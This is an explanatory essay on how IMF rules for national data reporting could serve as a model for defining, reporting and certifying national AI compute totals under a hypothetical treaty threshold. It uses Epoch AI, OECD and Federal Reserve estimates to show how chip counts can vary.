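# Certifying AI compute statistics for a treaty: what the IMF's data rules offer

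## Why a treaty would need certified figures, and what the IMF does with national statistics

A treaty trigger is a figure that automatically changes a state's obligations when it crosses a level written into the treaty. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such triggers. The figure is usually an amount of computing power, because the most capable AI systems need a great deal of it and because outsiders can count hardware more easily than they can judge software. The state would probably do the counting, since it knows most about the data centres on its territory, but it would also face stricter obligations if the count were high.

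Economic statistics have long had this conflict of interest. Governments report their own inflation, debt and foreign reserves, and lenders and other governments act on those figures. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has about 190 member countries, has collected such figures since the 1940s, and its present data rules date from 1995. Those rules offer one working model for an office that would certify a country's AI figures. The IMF's own practice is documented, but applying its methods to AI hardware is a design exercise, because no AI treaty with such triggers is in force.

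### Compute, capability scores and an invented trigger

Compute, the processing capacity of specialised AI chips, can be counted in two ways. A stock of compute is the capacity of the chips installed in a building or country. A quantity of compute is the number of arithmetic operations used, for example to train one model. Economists make the same distinction between a government's debt and its yearly deficit. The quantity is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Capacity is a speed, measured in FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of proposed AI agreements, explains that a treaty threshold can take either form.

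Chips differ widely in speed, so a plain count of them would be a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's speed as a number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets one H100e at 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100e, so a hall with 1,000 H100s and 500 of the faster chips holds 2,000 H100e.

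The quantity of computation that a stock of chips can perform depends on how long the chips run. At its full rated speed, a single H100e would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that recurs in the proposals below. Sixteen would need about two years, and a million would need about 17 minutes. Real training is slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, but the proportions hold. A stock figure therefore measures how much computation a country could perform, while a quantity measures computation that somebody has already performed. The stock is also easier to see from outside, because chips sit in buildings that draw power. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that other states have no reliable view of the computations a state runs.

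*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety work by the time models reach 205 points on the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which scores models on tests of what they can do. The post puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. The proposal applies to companies, but a treaty could also use a capability score to trigger obligations for states.

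The argument for a capability score is that it measures what people worry about, while compute is only a proxy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposal on compute, but acknowledges that nobody knows how much training compute yields a dangerous model and that better algorithms keep raising what a given amount can achieve. A compute level that seems cautious when governments sign may be too generous a few years later. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's position, lists the practical advantages of compute: it is physical, detectable and measurable, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

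A concrete clause makes the certifier's problem easier to follow. This one is invented, and no proposal contains it:

> If a state's installed AI chips total more than 1 million H100e on 31 December, then from the following 1 July it shall notify the treaty body before any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and admit the body's monitors to the data centre used for the run.

A state below the threshold has to give the treaty body only its yearly total. If a state with 1,050,000 H100e reports 940,000, about a tenth less, it keeps its data centres closed to monitors for another year. Its officials could reach that figure without forging anything, by leaving out chips that are at a military site, still in crates, or owned by a foreign company. Each omission might look defensible on its own. An honest office with poor records could arrive at the same figure. A government might also overstate its total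 to look like a leading power, or to gain influence if the treaty gave large holders of compute more votes.

Public information would not settle such a case. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China, which leaves 3.36 million with smaller companies and unknown owners. That remainder is more than three times the number in the invented clause, although Epoch AI counted chips and the clause counts H100e. Even when the owner is known, the chips may be in another country, and Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the total. Its search for facilities covered only large sites, so a better-funded search would find more.

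The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. But it expects the more sophisticated checks, which are built into the chips, to take a few years to develop and install, and it lists self-reporting among the techniques a gradual approach could start with. A treaty might therefore depend heavily on countries' own figures for at least those first years.

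### What reformers have proposed and what governments have agreed

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in the United States, want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is well below the compute used to train the largest current models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. Any group of chips above 16 H100 equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

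The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft puts the same levels into treaty articles and adds a lower ceiling, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model. A run of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP needs no permission, but a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP falls in the middle band, so the state must report it to a new international agency before it starts and include the training code and an estimate of the operations. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The draft's writers call their thresholds guesses that need further study.

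These limits apply to single training runs and single clusters of chips. The invented clause applies to a national total instead, because the IMF is used to working with totals that a government compiles from many sources and reports about itself. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the draft treaty would give each party 120 days to inventory every cluster above the limit, and someone could add up the inventory.

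Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals that describe their enforcement measures in detail. Seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reports on how much compute is in use, but only some name a numerical threshold. The idea that states or companies should hand over figures is therefore common in this literature, but there is little agreement on what the thresholds should be.

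Governments have agreed to much less than this. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, but their summit produced no major breakthrough, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). In Shenzhen in November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

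Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from the Prime Minister's Office dated 30 November 2026, lists four guardrails for the compact. One is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The statement sets no numerical level, so a certifier would not yet have anything to certify.

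### The IMF and its instruments

Governments founded the IMF in 1944 to keep exchange rates and international payments orderly. It lends to members that run short of foreign currency and reviews every member's economy, which it calls surveillance. Each member appoints a governor to the Board of Governors, the IMF's highest body, which normally meets once a year. An Executive Board of 25 directors in Washington runs the institution from week to week, with votes weighted largely by members' financial contributions. The Managing Director chairs the Executive Board and heads the staff, who do most of the work on data. Each country has a team of economists, and a Statistics Department advises these teams.

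IMF staff collect, question and grade the figures, but only the Board can find that a member has broken its obligations. This split matters for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty similarly places an executive council of 15 states above a technical secretariat led by a director-general, but each state on that council has one vote.

Article VIII, Section 5 of the IMF's founding treaty obliges every member to supply the economic data that the IMF needs for its work, as accurately as practicable, but excuses members that are unable to do so. The IMF's Board lengthened the list of required data in 2024 and gave members one to three years to adjust.

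The Article IV consultation is the IMF's regular review, usually yearly, of a country's economy and its government's policies. Staff meet the country's officials and write a report for the Executive Board. The report includes a Data Adequacy Assessment, which grades the country's data from A to D on how well they serve the review.

Countries that voluntarily subscribe to the Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS) commit to publishing a set list of statistics at a set frequency and within a set delay. They also publish metadata explaining how they defined and compiled each figure.

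The Data Quality Assessment Framework (DQAF) is a checklist for the institutions and methods behind a statistic. The IMF's Statistics Department uses it to judge whether a country follows good statistical practice, including internationally accepted methods.

If a member withholds required data or supplies inaccurate data, the Managing Director can take the case to the Executive Board, which can find a breach and demand corrective steps. If the member does not take them, the Board can issue a declaration of censure, as it did against Argentina in 2013. A member that still refuses can lose access to IMF loans, then its voting rights, and finally its membership.

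### Publishing, assessing, judging adequate and certifying

People often say that the IMF "checks" or "approves" a country's numbers when they could mean any of four different acts. A treaty with triggers would depend on the one that the IMF seldom performs. The reported figure of 940,000 H100e can illustrate how the four differ.

The government publishes the figure by putting it on a website on the promised date, with a note on which chips it counted. Readers can then dispute it, which makes a falsehood easier to spot and more embarrassing to maintain. But a figure published on time with full notes can still be wrong.

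To assess the method, an outside statistician looks at how the office reached the figure of 940,000. The statistician checks whether the office has the legal power to demand returns from data-centre owners, whether it reconciles those returns with import records, and whether a minister can change the result. A good assessment makes the figure more credible but does not confirm it, since a sound office can still receive false returns. The IMF uses its Data Quality Assessment Framework (DQAF) for this kind of assessment.

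The figure can be judged adequate only for a stated purpose. Suppose the true total may be up to 10 percent above or below the reported one. That is probably accurate enough to forecast electricity demand. But it can't show whether the state is below the invented trigger of 1 million, because the true total could be as high as 1,034,000. The same margin of error would be adequate for the treaty if the state had reported 300,000.

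IMF staff judge separately whether a country's statistics follow good practice, whether they are adequate for analysis, and whether the country has met its reporting duty. *Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2026), the IMF's guidance note for country teams, gives the example of a country that last updated the base year of its national accounts more than ten years ago. Good practice calls for an update every five to ten years, so the method falls short. The team may still rate the data broadly adequate for its analysis if the structure of the economy has hardly changed, but it could give a lower rating if the economy is changing fast and has new industries. According to the note, a country can also provide everything that Article VIII, Section 5 requires and still leave staff with too little data for an in-depth analysis.

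Certifying the figure means formally stating that the treaty may rely on it. The certifier would declare that, for the purposes of the clause, the state holds 940,000 H100e and the stricter duties do not apply. Other governments would then have to accept that those duties do not apply, even if they doubted the number, and the certifier would share the blame if the number proved false. The certifier might have inspectors' findings to support the declaration, or only documents.

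The IMF mostly publishes national statistics and judges whether they are adequate. An A in the yearly review means that a country's data as a whole are adequate for surveillance, not that the IMF has confirmed individual figures such as the inflation rate or the level of reserves. Under IMF guidance, staff who have reason to prefer their own estimate to an official figure should label it as an estimate and explain why they used it. This requires no ruling on whether the official figure is false. The Board makes a formal ruling only when it finds that a member committed a breach by failing to supply data or supplying inaccurate data. IMF lending comes closer to certification, because a reported figure can decide whether a country receives money.

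## Defining national compute so that two countries count the same thing

The invented clause applies when "a state's installed AI chips total more than 1 million H100e". A certifier could not yet test a figure against it, because it does not define which chips belong to the state, when a chip counts as installed, which processors are AI chips, or how to convert them into H100e. For the same hardware, one honest statistical office could report half as much as another.

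### Whose chips

A chip, its owner and its user can be in different countries. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry updated in November 2026, covers a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. It lists the centre's current capacity as zero and projects 253,000 H100e for December 2026. The owner of the chips is probably G42, an Emirati technology company, and the user is OpenAI, an American one. Counting by location or owner would assign the chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), while counting by user would assign them to the United States. If the UAE counted by location and the United States by user, both would report the same 253,000 H100e, whereas neither would report them if the two countries swapped methods.

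Estimates of China's share of world compute also vary with the method. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. The two estimates cover different periods and rest on different evidence, so the difference in definition does not explain the whole gap. Smuggling may explain much of it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

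Counting by user is harder still. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, but cloud companies owned virtually all of it. The estimate excludes the capacity Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise OpenAI's figure by up to a quarter. Epoch AI includes the equivalent capacity in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays its cloud partners for it. Similar uses are therefore counted differently because the companies' contracts differ.

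Counting compute by where the chips are located suits the invented clause best, because the clause obliges a state to admit monitors to data centres, which a government can readily do only on its own territory. But a state could then stay below the threshold while its companies rented chips abroad. Those chips would count towards the host country's total, which helps only if the host has joined the treaty.

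### Which chips, and from what date

No sharp line separates AI chips from other processors. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) accepted any chip listed in an existing dataset of machine-learning hardware. For other chips, they looked for features such as low-precision arithmetic, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, and very fast memory. They were still unsure about Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer with more than 100,000 processors that work mainly as ordinary central processors but can also handle AI calculations. They included it, but a government trying to stay under a threshold could have given a reasonable justification for leaving it out.

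The study also left out any system that opened with less than 1 percent of the leading system's performance at the time. In March 2025 the leader had 200,000 chips, so the cut-off was equivalent to about 2,000 of them. The cut-off rises as the leader grows, which is sensible in a study of the largest machines. In a treaty, the same rule would count an older cluster but exclude an identical newer one.

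The date matters because chips spend time in warehouses and on building sites. Epoch AI tries to count chips in its sales database when they are ready to install, whether or not they are running. Installation can take weeks or months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chipmakers may record a sale before the chips are ready to install, when they deliver them to a company that assembles servers. By the figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, world compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, or about 27 percent a quarter. If a state's stock grew at that rate and its data centres took three months to install new chips, it might have 1,050,000 H100e delivered by 31 December but only about 830,000 installed. The state would be above the invented threshold if delivered chips counted, but well below it if only installed chips did.

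Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have gone out of service. It expects this to matter little while the stock is growing so fast, but a treaty would eventually need a rule for old chips, especially those that could return to service.

### From chips to H100e

A country's total in H100e depends on which of a chip's rated speeds the office uses. Epoch AI uses peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100. The table applies its ratios to an imaginary country with 750,000 chips.

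| Chip | Number | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 200,000 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 200,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 300,000 | 1,299 | 0.656 | 196,900 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 250,000 | about 5,000 | 2.53 | 632,500 |
| All chips | 750,000 | | | 1,029,400 |

The country is 3 percent over the threshold. If its office decides that 30,000 of the H100s were still in crates, the total drops to 999,400 and the stricter duties do not apply.

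Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits make the arithmetic coarser but faster, and AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and now increasingly to 8. According to Epoch AI, the choice of precision usually makes little difference to a chip's H100e count, because most chips, like the H100, double their speed when the number of bits halves. But if a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, so a chip as fast as an H100 at 16 bits counts as half an H100e.

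This rule probably affects China more than the United States. Pilz and colleagues count 850,000 H100e in the American systems in their data and 110,000 in the Chinese ones, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. The ratio in 16-bit operations per second is only 4.8 to 1. (Their text gives the American lead as "almost 9 times", which matches neither ratio.) The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty defines the H100e by its 16-bit speed, which would make the Chinese total about 192,000. A country with the same mix of chips as those Chinese systems that reported 600,000 H100e in Epoch AI's unit would have nearly 1,050,000 in the draft treaty's unit.

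Chipmakers often quote a still higher speed that assumes sparsity, meaning that the chip skips multiplications by zero. This doubles Nvidia's rated speeds if the zeros fall in a regular pattern. The H100's sparse 8-bit speed is 3,958 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI uses the ordinary, or dense, speed. If the imaginary country's office divided its chips' dense speeds by the H100's sparse speed, it would report 514,700 H100e instead of 1,029,400, and it could cite the manufacturer for every speed it used. The mistake would be easy to make, because 1,979 trillion is both the H100's dense 8-bit speed and its sparse 16-bit speed.

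Some chips have no single published speed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, Epoch AI, 2025) lists published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. A million of these chips could therefore count as anything from 283,000 to 404,000 H100e.

All of these are peak speeds. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve about 40 percent of the peak, but the real rate depends on the network, the software and the job. Only the operator can measure it, so achieved speed would be a poor basis for a national total. For most chips, peak speed can be looked up by model number, but it can mislead. Pilz and colleagues note that Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale in China, has a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but runs finished models about as well in some uses because of its memory. A million H20s would add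 only about 143,000 H100e to a country's total. Epoch AI has since built a separate index for running finished models, and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year in which 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A treaty could leave much less room for dispute by listing a rating for each chip model in an annex. States would report only how many chips of each model they had, and the certifier would convert the counts into compute.

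### A ranking that counted plans as chips

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists the United States at 39.7 million H100 equivalents, the UAE at 23.1 million, Saudi Arabia at 7.2 million and China at 400,000. The ten countries in the ranking total about 79 million. But Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate for the whole world was a little over 15 million, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

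TRG Datacenters took 746 entries from Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips. The database records whether each cluster is operating, planned or closed, and Epoch AI warns in *GPU clusters* that planned systems are less certain. Pilz and colleagues excluded 113 planned systems before analysing the data, but TRG Datacenters evidently left planned systems in.

The data published with the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) separate existing capacity from planned capacity. Converted at the H100's 16-bit speed, the United States had about 1.4 million H100e of existing capacity in July 2025, and 41 million when plans up to 2030 are included. Plans therefore make up about 97 percent of the larger figure and explain nearly all of the American entry in the ranking. The data do not list the UAE separately, but all countries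 outside the United States, China and the European Union together had about 200,000 H100e of existing capacity, so some 99 percent of the Emirati 23.1 million must have been plans. Much of it was probably a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that includes Stargate UAE (The National, 2025).

Dividing TRG Datacenters' compute total for the UAE by its chip count would have exposed the error. Each of the 188,000 chips it credited to the country would have to be worth 123 H100 equivalents (H100e), whereas a GB200 is worth 2.53.

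TRG Datacenters also seems to have treated countries differently in its ranking, comparing Emirati plans with existing Chinese hardware. Its figure for China, 400,000 H100e, is close to the 360,000 or so that Federal Reserve staff found in existing Chinese systems. The staff left out Chinese plans because they had too little information. In an earlier note that counted only existing systems, the Federal Reserve (2025) put the United States at 74 percent of world capacity, China at 14 percent and the European Union at 4.8 percent. In the ranking, China has 0.5 percent of the ten-country total and the UAE has 29 percent.

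Removing the plans would not have produced national totals either, because the database covers only 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. Adjusting for that coverage would put the American figure for mid-2025 between 7 and 14 million H100e. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is similar, giving the United States 72 percent of compute since 2022, or about 11 million out of 15 million. The ranking was therefore three or four times too high for the United States. It was about five times too low for China, because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a Chinese total of roughly 2 million.

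### What the OECD counts

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has its own method. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta et al., 2025) counts cloud regions, the places where a provider such as Google or Amazon houses computers that anyone can rent, and records which AI chips customers can get in each. The method covers nine providers that together receive over 70 percent of world spending on public cloud services. A smaller pilot in 2023, reported in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, found 187 regions in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had public cloud chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them.

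The OECD has since automated the work. Its software queries seven providers about each availability zone, a subdivision of a region, and sorts the chips on offer into four tiers. It then assigns each zone the tier of its best chip. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, shares the top tier with the much newer B300, and the providers do not disclose how many chips they have. A zone with one rack of A100s therefore gets the same classification as a zone with 100,000 B300s.

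The count also leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers. Oracle and CoreWeave, two of OpenAI's main suppliers, are not yet among the seven providers, though the OECD intends to add them. The method does treat every country alike. The information is public, collecting it costs little, and another researcher could repeat the queries. The count shows where a company or university can rent AI chips, but a certifier could not use it to tell whether a state had 940,000 H100e or 1,050,000.

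### How Epoch AI arrives at its figures

Epoch AI has to infer the number of chips from what companies and analysts publish. For Nvidia, it starts with reported data-centre revenue and subtracts revenue from networking equipment, software and cloud services before estimating chip numbers. Prices are a large source of error. AMD disclosed that it sold more than $5 billion of AI chips in 2024, and its main chip that year, the MI300X, cost between $10,000 and $15,000. At those prices, $5 billion in MI300X sales would mean anywhere from 333,000 to 500,000 chips.

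Chips from other makers have to be estimated differently. Two large campuses hold an estimated 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's analysts judge that this is about half of all Trainium2s, which gives a total of 2 to 3 million. For Huawei, they combine outside estimates to get 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000. The US Commerce Department's estimate was only 200,000 chips, or about 160,000 H100e at most, far below that range. The analysts suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. They may be right, but their range depends on that judgement, and the true figure could easily lie outside it if they chose the wrong sources.

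Most of the ranges for chip sales extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. A certifier with no better data could be fairly confident that a state was below the invented threshold only if the central estimate was under about 670,000 H100e, and above it only if the estimate exceeded 1.5 million. The uncertainty for a single country would probably be greater, because the certifier would also have to work out where the chips went.

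Epoch AI assigns chips to owners using company disclosures and analysts' estimates of who bought what. It then runs a simulation that draws each uncertain input from a plausible range. For example, it estimates that Google holds almost 4 million H100e of its own chips, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them.

The estimates for users depend heavily on what each company has disclosed. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into 1.74 million H100e, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, when power gave 384,000 and spending gave 506,000. The evidence for Anthropic was weaker because Epoch AI relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity.

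National shares come from customs and production data. Two governments report each shipment, so an outsider can compare their customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. A state that wanted to hide imported chips from a certifier would have to worry about its suppliers' records as well as its own.

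### A manual for compute

Economists settled similar questions about national output by writing manuals. The System of National Accounts (SNA), published jointly by the United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank, the OECD and the European Commission, sets out what a statistical office should include in gross domestic product (GDP) and how to value it. The SNA includes measures based on both location and ownership. GDP measures production within a country, while gross national income adds what residents earn abroad and subtracts what foreigners earn in the country. A compute manual could likewise define one total by location and another by owner, and a treaty could specify which one it uses.

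The SNA covers the three omissions that could bring a total of 1,050,000 H100e down to 940,000. A foreign company's local subsidiary belongs to the host economy, so its data centre would count there. A military base belongs to the economy of the state that runs it, even on foreign soil. Equipment generally counts once the firm that will use it owns it, even if it is still in crates. A treaty might use other rules for chips, but once the rules were written down, an office could no longer present such omissions as a matter of interpretation.

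Offices can apply the same manual differently. Customs services classify goods by the Harmonized System, a shared international list of codes. Federal Reserve data for July 2025 show that the United States recorded 2.3 times as much in imports from Taiwan under the code for computer processing units as Taiwan recorded in exports to the United States. The American figure for other computer units was less than a quarter of the Taiwanese one. But the two countries' totals for the three codes that the Federal Reserve uses for AI equipment differed by only 3 percent, so the two services had probably put many of the same servers under different codes.

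No international body appears to be writing a manual of this kind for compute. The OECD comes closest. In an OECD (2021) note, a task force announced plans for a common framework to measure domestic AI compute. The OECD's later *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* reported that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity, although China's government does publish a compute figure. In the OECD's *AI Compute*, its expert group still describes its task as helping to establish "a basic framework". So far the OECD offers only counts of cloud regions, but it hopes to add electricity use and data-centre capacity.

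China is not a member of the OECD, so it might not accept even a finished OECD manual as the basis for a treaty. The SNA has wider authority because the UN Statistical Commission adopts it. Until a comparable manual exists for compute, a treaty would have to include its own definitions, as the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft does for the H100e. It would also have to give someone the power to rate new chips as they come onto the market.

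## Making reporting a duty: Article VIII, Section 5 and its exceptions

A manual would tell a statistical office how to count chips, but the government could still withhold the count. Mexico in 1994, and Thailand and South Korea in 1997, were slow to report their reserves and other data. According to the IMF's *Strengthening the Effectiveness of Article VIII, Section 5* (2003), those delays hampered the IMF's efforts to spot weaknesses and prevent financial crises. Most members send the IMF far more data than they have to. If a member doesn't cooperate, Article VIII, Section 5 of the IMF's founding treaty gives the IMF a legal claim to the data.

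### The treaty's list and the Board's list

The clause lets the IMF require any information it "deems necessary for its activities" and names twelve kinds of national data as the minimum. These include official holdings of gold and foreign currency, trade by country, the balance of payments, national income, price indices and exchange rates. Governments drew up the list in 1944, so it covers gold production but not the budget deficit or the money supply.

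Misreporting breaches the duty only if the data are on the list. Between 1996 and 1998, Jordan misreported its national income and its budget. The IMF's management regarded the national income figures as a breach of the treaty, but not the budget figures, because the list did not include budgets. For the same reason, Egypt did not breach the treaty when it greatly understated its budget deficit for 1998/99. A compute treaty could leave a similar gap. If it listed only chips on a state's own territory, a government could give false answers about the capacity its companies rent abroad without breaching the reporting duty.

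Only a treaty amendment can remove an item from the 1944 list, so the IMF does not enforce the items it considers outdated, such as gold production. The Executive Board can add items by decision, but staff and management cannot. In 2004 the Board adopted Annex A, a further list of twelve items including the money supply, government revenue and spending, and external debt. In April 2024 it added fifteen more, which take effect in stages.

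| New data | Members that must report | First period |
|---|---|---|
| Total debt of all levels of government | All | 2025 |
| Most indicators of banks' financial health; banks' assets and lending | All | Third quarter of 2025 |
| House price index | Those with systemically important financial sectors | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Central banks' currency intervention and swap lines | All | Second half of 2026 |
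| Government debt by maturity, currency and type of creditor; government's liquid assets | All | 2027 |
| Assets and lending of financial companies other than banks | Those with systemically important financial sectors | Third quarter of 2027 |

This is slow by the standards of AI. The IMF's *Review of Data Provision to the Fund for Surveillance Purposes* (2024) dates the Board's first informal discussion of the changes to March 2019, eight years before the last of the new data fall due. Under the IMF decision that adopted the changes, the next review should normally wait at least five years. If world compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow nearly 120-fold in five years. A treaty body would need to review its list every year, and probably its chip ratings more often.

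The phase-in periods suit the IMF because most members already produced much of the new data. No country had figures on its national AI compute capacity when the OECD looked into it, so some delay would be reasonable for compute too. But at the same growth rate, compute stocks would grow almost 18-fold during a three-year phase-in, before the first report. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft allows 120 days for a first inventory, which looks more realistic, though demanding.

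The last group in the table is a more useful precedent. The Board may ask more of some members than of others if an economic difference affects the data the IMF needs. At the time of the review, 46 members had financial sectors that the IMF classed as systemically important. A compute treaty could likewise have most states report a single total and large holders report details. Detailed reporting would have to start at about 350,000 H100e to give a year's warning before a state reached the invented trigger of 1 million, because a state growing at the world rate would go from 350,000 to 910,000 in a year.

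### Agreeing on a method and delivering the data

IMF staff and each government need a shared view of how to compile the required figures, which the IMF calls an understanding. General understandings, the defaults, draw on international manuals and cover the method, the scope, and how often and how soon the country reports. For GDP, the default is to follow the System of National Accounts and report every quarter, within three months. A country can instead reach a specific understanding with staff, for example to use an older manual or report less often.

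Under the IMF's guidance note, staff must justify any weaker terms by the country's capacity or circumstances. They also have until the end of 2026 to write down existing specific understandings, some of which are only long-standing practice. A member that follows the understanding that applies to it will not be found in breach.

Specific understandings on definitions would be dangerous in a compute treaty. One state might agree to count chips on delivery and another only after installation. The same purchases could then put the first state above the hypothetical trigger and leave the second below it. IMF economists can allow for such differences when they interpret the data, but a trigger applies the same threshold to every state's figure. The treaty could safely let states use different sources, such as customs records or returns from data-centre operators, as long as they were counting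 the same thing.

The time limit also matters. The IMF's default for total government debt is a yearly figure, due within nine months of the end of the year. On that timetable, a compute total for 31 December could arrive as late as 30 September, three months after the stricter duties in the invented clause should have started. With the three months allowed for GDP, the figure would be due by 31 March, leaving the certifier three months for questions.

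Members can deliver their data in several ways. Most send it directly to IMF staff. If staff agree, a government can instead publish the data on its own website or report it to an official body it belongs to, as European Union members do with Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. A government can also report directly to the Executive Board, although this is rare. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates once supplied figures on their foreign assets and liabilities through their Executive Directors during Board discussions.

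A government does not fulfil the duty if staff find its figures on a commercial service such as Bloomberg, unless it has also published them or delivered them in another accepted way. Under the same rule, a state could not cite Epoch AI's estimates or Nvidia's sales reports instead of producing its own count.

IMF staff must not be the source of the data either. They may help a government estimate a required figure only if the government lacks the capacity to produce it, although they can always make estimates for their own analysis. A compute certifier would have good reason to follow the same rule. If it had produced the number itself, its certificate would add little, and the state could later disown the figure. But the rule would leave the certifier without a figure when a state reports nothing. IMF staff can continue their analysis with their own estimate, whereas under the treaty a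 decision on whether the stricter duties applied would be due by 1 July.

### States that cannot count their chips

The treaty requires the IMF to consider "the varying ability of members" to supply data. Under the Board's 2004 decision, a member is not in breach if it was unable to provide the data or to make them more accurate. To use this capacity defence, the member must show that it was unable, but the IMF gives it the benefit of any doubt.

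According to the IMF's 2024 review, a government has no defence if it admits to having the information but refuses to hand it over, and clearly has one if a natural disaster has destroyed its infrastructure. In less clear cases, the IMF considers how complex the data are and how developed the country is. The defence is not meant to last indefinitely, since the member must work to improve its statistics. Meanwhile, it must send the best provisional figures it can.

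It can be fair to require partial data from countries that cannot supply complete data. In April 2003 only 83 countries, fewer than half the membership, reported their international investment position, which compares what residents own abroad with what foreigners own in the country. The IMF paper from that year accepted that private holdings were hard to measure, but presumed that every country could at least report those of its government and central bank. A compute treaty could similarly presume that every state can count the chips in government facilities and large commercial data centres.

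Few states near the invented trigger could plausibly claim they couldn't afford to count their chips, since a million H100e would cost roughly $31 billion at 2025 prices. Smuggling is a more plausible reason for an incomplete count. Smuggled chips probably make up about a third of China's total, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and a government may honestly not know where they are. It may also have chosen not to look, and a certifier could rarely tell the difference. If a third of a state's 1,050,000 H100e had been smuggled in and it reported only the remaining 700,000, the benefit of the doubt would protect it from a finding of breach.

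It would be fair not to blame a state for an incomplete count, but that should not settle which figure the treaty uses. The IMF seldom has to separate these two questions, because no duty under Article VIII, Section 5 takes effect when GDP passes a certain level. If the treaty's stricter duties took effect at a certain level of compute, a state excused for an incomplete count would also escape those duties, and so would benefit from keeping poor records.

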